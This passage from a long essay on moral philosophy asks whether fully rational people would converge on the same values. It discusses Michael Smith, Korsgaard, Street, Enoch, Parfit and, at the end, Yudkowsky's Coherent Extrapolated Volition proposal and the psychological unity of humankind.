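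Sobel lists other things that may have produced the agreement. Past arguments often contained errors of fact or logic. Some people were in no position to object to the outcome, and some speakers persuaded others for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. The parties also usually shared a culture and a moral education. A word such as "brutality" expresses disapproval, so people who use it the same way already share part of a moral outlook. When they come to agree through argument, the argument may only reveal agreement they already had.

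Sobel thinks history would support Smith only if there were several cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Smith did not supply any. He endorsed Parfit's suggestion that religious belief had held back moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics is still very young. But if that is right, much of the agreement in the historical record rested on religious authority, and Smith can't use it as evidence of what reason would achieve without religion.

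Sobel's objections remove Smith's evidence for convergence but don't show that rational people's desires would fail to converge. Dalsotto goes further and argues that rational people would more likely disagree unless some standard determines which desires are correct. Since Smith held that reasons exist only if rational people's desires would converge, Dalsotto concludes that Smith's theory is really an error theory.

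### What correct deliberation can change

The convergence requirement drew criticism from the start. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published "Troubles for Michael Smith's Metaethical Rationalism" in 1996, and Smith names them and Lenman among the many critics who focused on the requirement. Hubin asked whether anything in Smith's description of deliberation would make people's desires converge.

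Hubin allows that information can affect our desires more than some Humeans suppose. A man who enjoys dangerous sports for their own sake might learn that they frighten his family, and try to get rid of the desire because he cares more about his family. Someone who wants to be happy might find that this desire makes other people distrust him and so makes him unhappy. But in both cases the information changes one desire only because the person has another, so it would not produce the same change in someone who lacked the second desire.

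Smith's argument therefore depends mostly on coherence, and Hubin doubts that coherence makes desires better. Suppose he wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. His desires would be more coherent if he wanted all three berries and neither citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake he is making now. He could also make them more coherent by wanting all five fruits. Each change alters two of his desires, so it isn't clear which he should make.

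Hubin has a general version of this problem. He calls one set of desires an admissible successor of another if a person could get from the first to the second by correcting her beliefs and deliberating correctly, without any rational error. Write A(D) for all the admissible successors of the starting desires D. Three hypotheses can then be set side by side:

- Full convergence: there is one set of desires D* such that A(D) = {D*} for every D.
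- Underdetermination: for at least one D, A(D) has two or more members.
- Divergence: for at least one pair of people, correct deliberation leaves their desires further apart than they were at the start.

If either underdetermination or divergence is true, full convergence is false. Hubin thinks underdetermination is almost certainly true. Just as many theories fit any finite set of observations, many general desires could unify the same particular ones, so two people who begin with identical desires might choose different general ones. He illustrates divergence with two people who disagree slightly about how steeply income tax should rise with income. As they learn the facts and think them through, one comes to want a radically equal society and the other a free market with little interference.

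These two hypotheses leave room for partial agreement. Wherever people start, every set of desires they could rationally reach might include a common core, such as a desire that children should not suffer, even if the rest varied. The taxpayers could share such a core. To show that there is no moral core, a critic needs an example of someone whose deliberation would never lead to it. Hubin's example is a person who wants others to suffer and die for its own sake. He sees no reason to think that this person would ever agree with someone who wants others to flourish, however long they both deliberated.

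Lenman's example is the Daleks, aliens from the television series *Doctor Who* who care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone who is not a Dalek. They are extremely ingenious in pursuing these goals, and their values are eccentric but coherent. A Dalek would hardly be moved by being called malignant. Lenman presents Smith with a dilemma about what "rational" means. If it means little more than consistent, Daleks can be rational, and no argument from rationality alone will persuade them. If it means something richer that Daleks lack, the definition already contains much of the morality that Smith wanted to derive from it. Smith replied in *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons* (1999) that Lenman's criticisms miss their target and that Lenman's own opposition to rationalism is implausible.

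Neither a Dalek nor Hubin's lover of suffering shows that human beings would disagree. Hubin grants that there may be no such people, or that any who exist may have other desires that would lead them to agree with everyone else. But he calls this "a lucky fact about human nature", which would not help Smith, because he needed reason itself to produce the agreement. That fact would be enough for the narrower claim that all human beings would reach the same answer, although Hubin says he is very pessimistic about that too.

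### Two parents and one life-preserver

Even if rational desires converged, people might still have conflicting reasons. Smith discussed a case in which two strangers are drowning on one side of you and your own child on the other. He accepted that you could justify saving your child by saying "it's my child". On his view, everyone has this kind of reason to save their own child, so these reasons seem compatible with convergence.

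Howard thinks special reasons to help particular people are harder to combine with convergence than Smith supposed. He imagines that two children are drowning, a parent of each is present, and there is only one life-preserver. Each parent has a special reason to save his or her own child. But Smith also held that people have reason to do what is desirable, and that what is desirable is the same for everyone. It would then have to be desirable that the first child is saved rather than the second, and also that the second is saved rather than the first. Howard thinks both could be true only if the two rescues were equally desirable. A bystander might well see them that way, but if they were equally desirable, neither parent would have a special reason to save his or her own child.

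Howard's solution is to attach value to aims as well as to events. Suppose a trick of the light makes one drowning child look like two, so that Ruth thinks she sees her own child and a stranger's. Saving "my child" and saving "the stranger's child" would be the same rescue, but the first aim is more worthy of her desire. He claims it is worthy of desire without qualification, not just relative to Ruth. But only Ruth can have this aim, because only she can think of the child as "mine" in the relevant way. When there is only one life-preserver, each parent has a valuable aim that the other can't adopt, and everyone can agree that both aims are valuable.

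This makes convergence consistent with special reasons. The parents agree in the *de se* sense, like the two people who each want the larger slice of cake, but they could both be fully rational, accept every claim in Howard's theory, and still struggle over the life-preserver.

### What Smith gave up in 2024

Thirty years after the book appeared, Smith wrote that its route to his theory of value leads to "a dead end". He now thinks the second stage of the argument failed because he had no good reason to say that all fully rational people would converge in their desires.

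He first asks what could explain the convergence. Coherence and unity can't, because people whose desires are coherent and unified can still want very different things. Information can't either, because the fully rational person in his theory is informed about the means to her ends, which leaves the ends open. The book explained the convergence by moral argument. As people tested their beliefs about what is desirable and sought reflective equilibrium, those beliefs would come to agree. Their desires would follow, because a rational person's desires fit her beliefs about what is desirable.

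Smith gives up the argument that such beliefs would come to agree, but he does not retract the claim that desires follow them. He accepts the objection, which he credits to Kelly and McGrath, that the conclusions of reflective equilibrium are only as credible as the judgements that go into it. We therefore have to know whose premises are credible before we can identify the ideal reasoners.

He illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names allude to the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon (contractualists judge actions by principles that nobody could reasonably reject). Both are excellent philosophers, and each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with contractualist ones. If one of them is not an ideal reasoner,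 we should be able to say what he did wrong.

Smith can't give the obvious answer, that this person's premises do not lead to knowledge of what is desirable. Someone who holds the tracking view could give it, because on that view the truth about what is desirable is independent of what ideal reasoners would agree to desire. On Smith's theory, what is desirable is whatever ideal reasoners would agree to desire, so he would need to know what they agree on to decide who counts as one, and he can't know that until he has decided.

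Smith had noticed this problem when he wrote the book. He answered then that people reason from bad premises when they are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never managed to define these faults without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. For example, a utilitarian may think Scanlon is arrogantly resisting a good argument, while a contractualist may think he is being principled.

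The book contained another argument for agreement. Morality is supposed to let people get along by freely doing what they have reason to do, and moral facts that even ideal reasoners could not discover would not help with this. So if there are moral facts, ideal reasoners would know them and would therefore agree. But this argument depends on there being moral facts. Smith had wanted to use the agreement of ideal reasoners to show that moral facts exist, so he could not assume that they do.

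He adds that the failure might count against his whole approach. If morality requires all possible ideal reasoners to agree, and nobody can show that they would, perhaps there are no moral facts of the kind he described. He says it is no surprise that some readers, including Richard Joyce, thought the book pointed towards an error theory.

Smith has not become an error theorist. He still thinks that the clash between the three claims is the central problem in moral philosophy, that moral requirements give everyone reasons regardless of what they want, and that what is desirable depends on what an idealised person would desire. He is less sure that his analysis describes what everybody means by moral words, since ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he had imagined. He still believes that all possible ideal agents would share some desires, namely that everyone be helped and that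 they themselves not interfere with others, but he now derives this from what it is to be an agent.

This shared set of desires is much smaller than the one he defended in 1994. Smith now says that he was wrong to demand convergence about reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Even if everyone were ideal, people might choose very different lives, and one person might choose differently at different ages. Their choices would rest on desires they merely happened to have. This no longer worries him, because he thinks such desires make it possible for people to decide for themselves how to live. Ruth and Colin could both be fully rational even if she chose the farm and he chose the city.

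## Whether being an agent fixes what one must value, 1996–2024

Smith still expects all ideal agents to share certain desires, but his argument for this is of a different kind from the one he gave up. Anyone who wonders what to do is an agent, a being that acts on its desires and on its beliefs about how to satisfy them. Ruth and Colin may differ in upbringing, temperament and taste, but neither can deliberate without being an agent. If being an agent commits a person to certain values, then Ruth, Colin and everyone else are committed to those values, whatever attitudes they start with. This may be the strongest philosophical reason to expect a single answer, because nobody has to decide whose starting attitudes are credible, and the agreement would not depend on luck.

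Philosophers call this approach *constitutivism* because it bases standards on what constitutes an agent. They often compare agency with chess. Someone who moves a rook diagonally breaks a rule that she took on by playing, whether or not she cares about it. Despite the similar name, constitutivism is narrower than the constitutive view. Lewis explained value by what people would value, but he didn't claim that agency commits anyone to particular values.

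### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard gave the best-known argument of this kind in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Suppose Ruth is a nurse who wants to go home early. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ruth can step back from her desire and ask whether to act on it. To decide, she has to treat something as a reason.
2. What she treats as a reason depends on her practical identities, the descriptions under which she values herself, such as nurse, mother or friend. As a nurse, she has a reason to stay with her patient.
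3. She could give up any one of these identities. But if she gave up all of them, she would have no reason to do anything.
4. So she needs some practical identity. This need does not come from being a nurse or a mother. It comes from her humanity, which here means being a reflective animal that needs reasons in order to act.
5. If she takes the reasons that her identities give her seriously, she must also take seriously the need that lies behind them. She must therefore value her own humanity.
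6. Reasons are public, so her humanity can't give reasons to her alone. She must value the humanity of others too.

Korsgaard's argument starts from valuing anything at all, so it applies even to Caligula, who values suffering. If she is right, valuing suffering would commit him to valuing his own humanity, and then his victims' humanity. An ideally coherent Caligula would therefore be impossible, because his values would contradict something he has to accept in order to have them.

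Step 5 is open to doubt, because people don't have to value everything that their values depend on. A stamp collector couldn't care about stamps without a capacity to be interested in things, but he may think only the stamps are worth anything. Korsgaard can answer that the dependence is closer, because on her view things have value because people confer it by choosing them on reflection. Ruth therefore can't dismiss the importance of the person who chooses and still regard the choice as authoritative. But someone who thinks a patient's pain matters in itself won't trace its importance back to the nurse, so they don't need to take the step.

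Korsgaard defends step 6 with an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a language can't be private to one person. If a stranger torments you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him, he can't hear your words as mere noise. He knows he would resent such treatment and would think his tormentor had a reason to stop. Korsgaard concludes that he must admit he has a reason to stop. However, understanding somebody's reason is different from sharing it. A chess player understands why her opponent has a reason to take her queen, but that gives her no reason to help. Ruth and Colin might each value their own humanity and agree only in the *de se* sense.

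In a commentary published in the same book, G. A. Cohen pointed out that a Mafioso also has a practical identity, which obliges him to do terrible things. Korsgaard granted that his obligations are in a sense real, but held that full reflection would lead him to give up the role. Whether reflection would do this depends on steps 5 and 6, because the earlier steps don't favour a nurse's identity over a gangster's. Samuel reports in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* that philosophers generally think attempts to derive a substantive morality from a thin notion of agency have failed. He denies that this was ever the real aim of Kantian constructivism, which he thinks aims to explain why normative facts have a grip on us.

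### What an ideal agent would want

Smith wants a similar conclusion but also thinks the existing arguments fail. He believes something close to Kant's claim that we must treat humanity as an end, but says he doesn't understand Kant's argument for it well enough to evaluate it. His own argument begins without moral premises. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard for what makes a good one. A good parasite, for instance, gets its nourishment from a host efficiently, and we can judge this without approving of parasites. Smith thinks agents are such a kind. Agents act to satisfy their desires, and some are better at it than others.

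An ideal agent does what she has reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning she would still succeed if things were slightly different. Smith first considers a Humean ideal agent, who has coherent desires and knows the means to her ends, but could want anything. Suppose Ruth has most reason to eat an apple, but the sight of a chocolate makes her want the chocolate more. If she has self-control, she eats the apple anyway. An agent with self-control does what she has reason to do more robustly than one without it, so Smith adds self-control to the ideal.

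Ruth faces two further obstacles. One is herself at other times, since at thirty she may ruin her health, which she will need at sixty for a project she doesn't yet care about. The other is the people around her, whose desires may conflict with hers. A Humean can suppose that Ruth's desires happen to fit with theirs, that she is strong enough to dominate them, or that she lives out of their reach. But then her success is fragile, because it depends on that condition holding.

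Smith's solution is to require two more desires. An ideal agent wants all agents to have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. Smith calls this wanting everyone to be helped. The agent also wants not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, unless they are interfering with others. Someone who lacks these desires is open to criticism, just like someone who lacks self-control. Smith also stipulates that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. If one of them somehow lost the desire not to interfere, she would still believe that she had reason not to, and her self-control would stop her from interfering.

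The argument is more convincing about a person's own future than about other people. When the younger Ruth protects her older self, the same agent does better over her life. The table covers the case of two agents. It assumes, using invented figures, that each succeeds in 95 out of 100 slightly different situations if the other wants not to interfere, and in 60 if the other doesn't care.

| | Colin wants not to interfere | Colin doesn't care |
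|---|---|---|
| Ruth wants not to interfere | Ruth 95, Colin 95 | Ruth 60, Colin 95 |
| Ruth doesn't care | Ruth 95, Colin 60 | Ruth 60, Colin 60 |

Smith's ideal agents are in the top left cell, and agents in general do better there than in the bottom right. But Ruth's figure depends entirely on Colin's desires, so she would do just as well in the bottom left cell, where he holds back and she doesn't. Smith can count her indifference as a defect only if he judges agents partly by what they do for other agents' success. An egoist could ask why being good at agency includes that. Smith acknowledges that he has not shown his conception of an ideal agent to be the best one, and leaves that argument for another occasion.

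Even if the argument succeeds in giving everyone reasons to help, not to interfere, and otherwise to do what they want, Smith says that the content and weight of these reasons remain extremely vague. Colin's reason to help favours donating the money to the distant child, and his reason to do what he wants favours buying the suit, but the argument doesn't determine which reason is weightier. Smith suggests that people could agree on social rules to make the reasons more precise. They could also use reflective equilibrium, starting from these three reasons instead of from the moral beliefs they feel surest of. That starting point would exclude Shinger's and Shcanlon's disputed premises, but people can make the same vague premise precise in different ways, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated agents did with a rule they shared.

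### Street's formal requirements

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that there is no value without creatures who value things, but she thinks being such a creature imposes only formal requirements. Suppose Colin says he absolutely must be in Rome tonight and that flying is the only way to get there, but insists he has no reason to fly. On Street's account, he hasn't really judged that he must be in Rome, because part of making that judgement is accepting that one has reason to take the necessary means. This requirement applies to anyone who takes themselves to have reasons, but it doesn't favour going to Rome over staying at home.

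Everything else depends on the values a person happens to start with and on what follows from them, given the non-normative facts. In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), Street argued that Korsgaard, in trying to derive more from agency, asks a question that makes no sense. Ruth can ask whether to go on being a nurse, because she can consult her other values. But if she sets aside all her values and asks whether she has reason to value anything, she has no standard by which any answer could be right or wrong. Street compares this to asking whether a building is taller without saying what it is taller than. If the question has no answer, Ruth doesn't need to value her humanity to answer it.

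### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Philosophers often object to views like Street's by imagining people whose values are strange but coherent. If Caligula's values are perfectly coherent, her view implies that he has reason to torture people, which many philosophers take to show that the view is false. Street replied in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that these examples look less damaging once we imagine in detail what such a person would have to be like.

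The coherent Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer, has a much less human mind than the Roman emperor had. The emperor presumably wanted admiration, feared assassins and was fond of a few people, so he had values that might, on reflection, have counted against his cruelty. The coherent Caligula would give up his favourite torture for years if patience brought him more victims, and he might fight a famine to keep the population large. He would gladly step aside for someone who could cause more suffering. He feels no pity or remorse, and no wish for company competes with his aim.

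On Street's view, this creature does have reason to torture people, but it doesn't follow that anyone should let him. Ruth's own values give her excellent reasons to stop him, and she can still detest him. She just can't accuse him of an error by standards he is committed to.

Parfit introduced the other famous eccentric in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about time or about himself, and he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. Parfit thinks his preference is plainly irrational.

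The case depends on what happens when Tuesday comes. On one reading, which fits Parfit's description, the man starts to care about Tuesday's pain at midnight. Suppose he has a mildly painful operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he pays £10 to swap it for an agonising one on Tuesday, and just after midnight he pays another £10 to change it back. He has spent £20 and still has his original appointment. If he foresees this on Monday, he will try to make the change irreversible. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street describes the man's earlier and later selves as effectively at war. By Smith's standard he is clearly a defective agent, since his Monday self interferes with his Tuesday self. Street can reply that neither self is inconsistent, and that the case now resembles a conflict between two people.

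On the other reading, he doesn't mind the pain even while he feels it on Tuesday. Some patients given morphine similarly say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. If his Tuesdays are like that, choosing Tuesday is as sensible as choosing a day when an anaesthetist is available.

In the 2009 article, Street instead urges a third interpretation. The man might suffer on Tuesday as anyone would but not regret the choice, even at the worst moment. His preferences then never change, so his earlier and later selves don't conflict, and nobody can charge him twice for moving the appointment. It is harder for Street to make this man sympathetic, but she can still ask what mistake he has made. He has no facts wrong, he chooses effective means to his ends, and his values are consistent.

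Parfit would answer that the man's mistake is failing to respond to a reason. The agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday, and for Parfit this gives the man a reason to avoid it whether he cares or not. Street denies that there are truths about reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so she and Parfit can agree on every detail of the man's psychology and still disagree about whether he is in error.

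### The shmagency objection

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argued that even if Korsgaard or Smith is right that Caligula fails as an agent, Caligula need not care. Enoch described a *shmagent*, which is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever constitutes agency. If agents must value humanity, Caligula can say that he is content to be a shmagent and carry on as before. Similarly, a chess player who moves her rook diagonally could say that she is playing "shmess". The rules of chess give her a reason to move the rook differently only if she has a reason to play chess.

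In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch says the problem is that the norms that come with agency may be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have, so they matter only if we have some independent reason to be agents. Basing values on agency instead of desires may therefore not remove the arbitrariness that worried Smith in 1994.

Constitutivists often reply that nobody can quit being an agent the way they can quit a game of chess. Caligula has to exercise his agency even to ask whether he should be an agent. But being unable to stop doing something doesn't show that its standards deserve respect. A prisoner who can't leave may still ask why he should obey the prison's rules.

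A better reply is that Caligula's question assumes too much. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could ground reasons for agents to act even if nobody has a further reason to be an agent. In the same way, a hungry person has a reason to eat even if she has no reason to be the kind of creature that gets hungry. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) similarly argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from.

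These replies may be enough to defend the authority of the norms, but they don't establish what the norms require, which matters more to whether idealised people would agree. Human beings can't become shmagents, so if agency led all of them to value humanity, they would agree, even if Enoch were right that they had no independent reason to value it. Street's objection is the greater threat to the one-answer claim because she denies that agency would lead them to any particular values.

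### Parfit's convergence claim

Parfit also thought that idealised people would agree, but for a different reason. He held the tracking view and believed in irreducibly normative truths, which no fact about agents or their desires makes true. In *On What Matters* (2011), he defended what he called the Convergence Claim. It says that nearly all of us would have similar normative beliefs if we met four conditions, which *Nietzsche's Mountain* (2017) also sets out:

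- We knew all the relevant non-normative facts.
- We used the same normative concepts.
- We understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully.
- No distorting influence affected us.

Agreement mattered to Parfit even though he believed in independent truths. On his view, the truth about the suit would remain the truth even if Colin never saw it. But he also thought that we can know such truths, and that to do so we have to rely on what seems plausible after careful thought, not on perception, empirical evidence or the meanings of words. If people in ideal conditions still found opposite things plausible, Ruth would have no good reason to trust her intuitions over Colin's. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, explains that Parfit worried about disagreeing with people whose judgement he thought as reliable as his own. He even feared that such disagreement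 might threaten the belief that anything matters.

Parfit therefore had to explain why people disagree now. He attributed some disagreement to religious and other non-moral beliefs, self-interest, and an unwillingness to lose face by admitting a mistake. He also suggested that people disagree less than they seem to. Two societies may apply the same principle differently, one raising children in families and the other communally. When Sidgwick said that a person ought to give up her life to save several strangers, he was referring to the reasons she has from an impartial point of view. Someone who denies that she ought to may be considering all her reasons, including those to care about her own life.

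Parfit also thought that some normative truths are imprecise and that some questions have no definite answer. If the farm and the city are only imprecisely comparable, Ruth and Colin are both wrong to insist that one must be better or that the two are exactly equal. In ideal conditions they would agree that neither is better. Such imprecision makes agreement more likely, but this agreement would not help Ruth choose.

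A reader's outline of Parfit's chapter on agreement, posted online as *(outline for presentation, Nov. 5)* (2013), questions whether all this is neutral enough. Parfit said that the Convergence Claim is empirical and that distorting influences must be purely procedural, so that the agreement isn't built in from the start. According to the outline, counting commitment to one's own beliefs as a distortion may beg the question. For example, an atheist may see a religious believer's persistence as stubbornness, while another believer may see it as loyalty.

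Friedrich Nietzsche was Parfit's hardest case, because he sometimes denied that suffering is bad in itself and even suggested that it may be good. Parfit replied that Nietzsche did not believe this for most of his life. According to T. R. Edward, Parfit also treated Nietzsche's suffering as a distorting influence, since believing that suffering is good helped him cope with it. That may be true, but if Nietzsche had concluded from the same illness that suffering is terrible, we would probably say that he spoke from experience. A procedural test for distortion would have to treat both conclusions alike.

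The outline also argues that people may agree on little when they agree that suffering is bad. If "suffering" already means having bad experiences, the claim is true by definition, and accepting it commits nobody to much. Parfit further claims that undeserved suffering is bad from an impartial point of view, which Caligula could reject without misusing any words.

Parfit also argued for agreement by claiming that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and rule consequentialism (on which people should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them) support the same principles. Their defenders, he wrote, are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Baumann grants the claim for the sake of argument but points out that the theories would still disagree about why acts are right. He also notes that the argument relies on Parfit's view that everyone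 has strong reasons to want what is impartially best, a view that someone in Colin's position might not accept.

### Possible eccentrics and actual people

A coherent Caligula would refute Korsgaard's and Smith's arguments even if he never existed, because those arguments are about every possible rational agent. But a merely possible Caligula is not evidence against Parfit's claim that nearly all of us would agree, because that claim is about actual people.

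The imaginary emperor would count against the claim about every human being only if a human upbringing could produce him. Most people grow up wanting company, comfort and approval, and these desires could conflict with a wish to make others suffer. Whether a person could lose all of these desires, or never have them, is a psychological question that describing an imaginary emperor can't answer.

Less strange people can disagree too. Suppose Ruth and Colin hate suffering equally, but Ruth gives her own child's suffering ten times the weight of a stranger's, while Colin gives his child's a hundred times. Neither of them is eccentric or inconsistent. Korsgaard's argument, if it works, requires both to value strangers but doesn't fix the ratio, and Smith leaves the weights vague. If Street is right, agency alone would never make their weights converge, however long they reflected.

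No rule of consistency forbids the man who ignores Tuesdays from being indifferent to future pain on that day, yet nobody seems to be like him. People of every culture care about their future pain, whichever day it will fall on. So human beings evidently share some attitudes that being an agent does not require. This is somewhat encouraging, because those attitudes might lead people to agree about what to value where agency alone does not.

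## The argument from shared human nature, 2004–2026

Evolution may explain why people share attitudes that an agent could lack. If it does, idealisation might lead human minds to the same values, even if it would lead other possible minds to different ones.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal people should give an artificial intelligence (AI) far more powerful than themselves. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people were better informed and wiser, and then act on that. He rejected any fixed list of moral principles because the programmers might choose badly and leave humanity stuck with their mistake. His proposal required combining the wishes of six billion people, whereas Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament dealt with only one person's.

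Yudkowsky's simplest case resembles Williams's gin and petrol. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, although his decision is for box A. Fred's volition is harder to find if he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and is asked how to design an AI. He would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he can't yet ask. Yudkowsky thought that different possible future Freds would probably design different AIs, so he did not assume that idealising even one person would give a single answer.

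### What the definition requires

The definition begins with people as they would be if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's about the box. Thinking faster includes thinking longer and more cleverly. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.

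The third improvement deals with desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. Because the standard is each person's own ideal, the same improvement would make a man more ruthless if he wished to be.

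Growing up further together means that the AI predicts how people would develop in each other's company rather than alone. Of the four improvements, this seems the most likely to produce agreement, since people who have spent longer together will have heard more of the same arguments. But the definition doesn't specify who talks to whom, or in what order.

Two further clauses limit what the AI may do with the results. Under the first, it may act only where the extrapolation converges, so if the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open. Under the second, it may act only where people's wishes cohere instead of interfering with each other.

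The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. The AI extrapolates people's wishes in the way they would want, so if Fred would not want his envy to count, the AI leaves it out. It also interprets the results as they would want, so the procedure can be rewritten or abolished if that is humanity's extrapolated wish.

This gives Yudkowsky a partial answer to Smith's problem, which was that he could not identify ideal reasoners without knowing what they would conclude. We can ask what people would call wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and use their answer in the next round. This avoids the circularity of asking what they would call wisdom if they were wiser, because the first round needs no account of wisdom. The programmers still have to choose where the process starts, and Yudkowsky allowed that different starting procedures might lead to different end points, each best by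 its own standard. He didn't mind, provided humanity ended up somewhere good to live, so his proposal doesn't depend on the one-procedure claim.

He also described three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nothing the AI can compute will narrow this down, his volition about bananas is spread out.
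- *Muddle* is inconsistency. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree. At a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

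Reducing one of these can increase another. More reflection might remove Fred's muddle but take him far from his present self. *CEV*, a forum post from 2014, argues that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder it is to make them cohere, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wants. It suggests first finding humanity's shared wishes and then extrapolating them.

The order of combining and reflecting can make a large difference. Suppose Ruth's outlook starts at 0.4 and Colin's at −0.1, and both change by the same rule as before, x → 1.5x − 0.5x³. If they reflect separately, Ruth approaches 1 and Colin approaches −1. If we average their outlooks first, we get 0.15, and reflection leads to 1. Combining first guarantees a single result, but Colin would have rejected it after reflecting on his own.

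### What happens when people's wishes conflict

Yudkowsky wanted coherence to depend on how strong and settled people's wishes are, not only on how many people share them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

Blocking an action would also be easier than authorising one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but was probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecake. He had second thoughts about these rules before he published them, because people may never get rid of a rule that requires compromise if they can change it only by compromise. He decided that humanity should be free to choose such rules for itself.

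He expected some conflicts to disappear during extrapolation, because many rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would disown. He also thought that hateful wishes tend to cancel out because they oppose each other, as those of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast may do. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everybody well, so their wishes reinforce each other.

Hatred between two groups cancels out only if they are fairly evenly matched, or if idealisation removes most of it. To take some invented figures, suppose that 45 people belong to one group and 45 to another, and each group wants good things for itself and harm for the other. Ten more people wish everyone well. Each group then has 55 people who wish it well and 45 who wish it harm, so the friendly wishes win. But if the groups have 60 and 30 members, only 40 people wish the smaller one well, while 60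 wish it harm.

Yudkowsky took this danger seriously. He imagined that only 20% of humanity might care about fairness, and that the other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings, since the voters would lose nothing by it. He refused to write a safeguard into the procedure, because programmers who guarantee the outcome they want replace humanity's judgement with their own. He would allow only a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off.

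If people's extrapolated wishes did not cohere, the AI was supposed to fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. He would let the programmers try a few other versions of the procedure, such as extrapolating further or changing the order of the steps, but he would not let them force an answer. Trying even a few versions makes any agreement they produce weaker evidence for the one-answer claim. If each of four versions had an independent one-in-five chance of producing agreement by accident, there would be a 59% chance that at least one did.

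The proposal therefore rests on the hope that people would agree, but doesn't assume they would agree on everything. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single grand theory of what to value to discover. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, the AI acts only to the extent that most extrapolated humans would want the same things. For example, nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about much else.

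### Why complex machinery spreads to everyone

The 2004 proposal doesn't explain why human wishes should overlap at all. Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) gives a reason to expect some similarity. A complex adaptation, such as an eye or an emotion, depends on many genes working together, and evolution has to add them one at a time. Suppose gene B is useful only to a creature that also has gene A. While A is rare, B hardly ever helps its carriers, so natural selection does little to spread it. Once nearly everyone has A, B helps nearly everyone who inherits it and can spread too.

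Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so an adaptation that needs several genes will rarely come together unless each of them is common. If an adaptation needs six genes, and each is independently present in 10% of the population, the chance that somebody has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If each is present in 99%, the chance is about 94%. Two rival complex designs could not easily persist side by side either, because children would inherit a mixture of parts from both. Yudkowsky concluded that complex adaptations must be universal within a sexually reproducing species. Birds of the same species may differ slightly in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings.

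He applied this to the brain. People in every known culture tell stories, make promises and become sexually jealous, and he claimed that they also use the same facial expressions for joy, fear and anger. The one exception he allowed to psychological unity was that men and women may differ where selection pushes the sexes in opposite directions.

One reader objected that gene A does not have to be nearly universal before gene B can spread. If B gives its carriers a 5% advantage when A is present and does no harm otherwise, and 20% of the population has A, B still has an average advantage of 1%, which might be enough for it to spread. But this objection affects how the genes become nearly universal more than whether they do. If A and B each do better when the other is present, both may go on spreading until almost everyone has them.

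Heritable differences of degree are more of a problem. Yudkowsky never denied them, since his argument concerns complex machinery and not how strongly each part works. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) draws on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who grant that humans have probably not had time to develop new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment, but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects. We can see the difficulty without settling how far this has happened. If Ruth's sympathy for strangers is naturally a little stronger than Colin's, they have the same emotion but may rank the same options differently.

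Selection can also keep people different. Yudkowsky asked why both forms of a gene that switches between two designs would persist, instead of the better form replacing the other. Several readers replied that a trait can be an advantage while it is rare and a handicap once it is common. Suppose that exploiting other people's trust brings a benefit of 12 − 40q, where q is the share of exploiters in the population, and that being trustworthy always brings 8. Exploiters do better when their share is below 10% and worse when it is above, so it settles at 10% and both types persist. One reader suspected that selection maintains many rare personality types in human populations this way.

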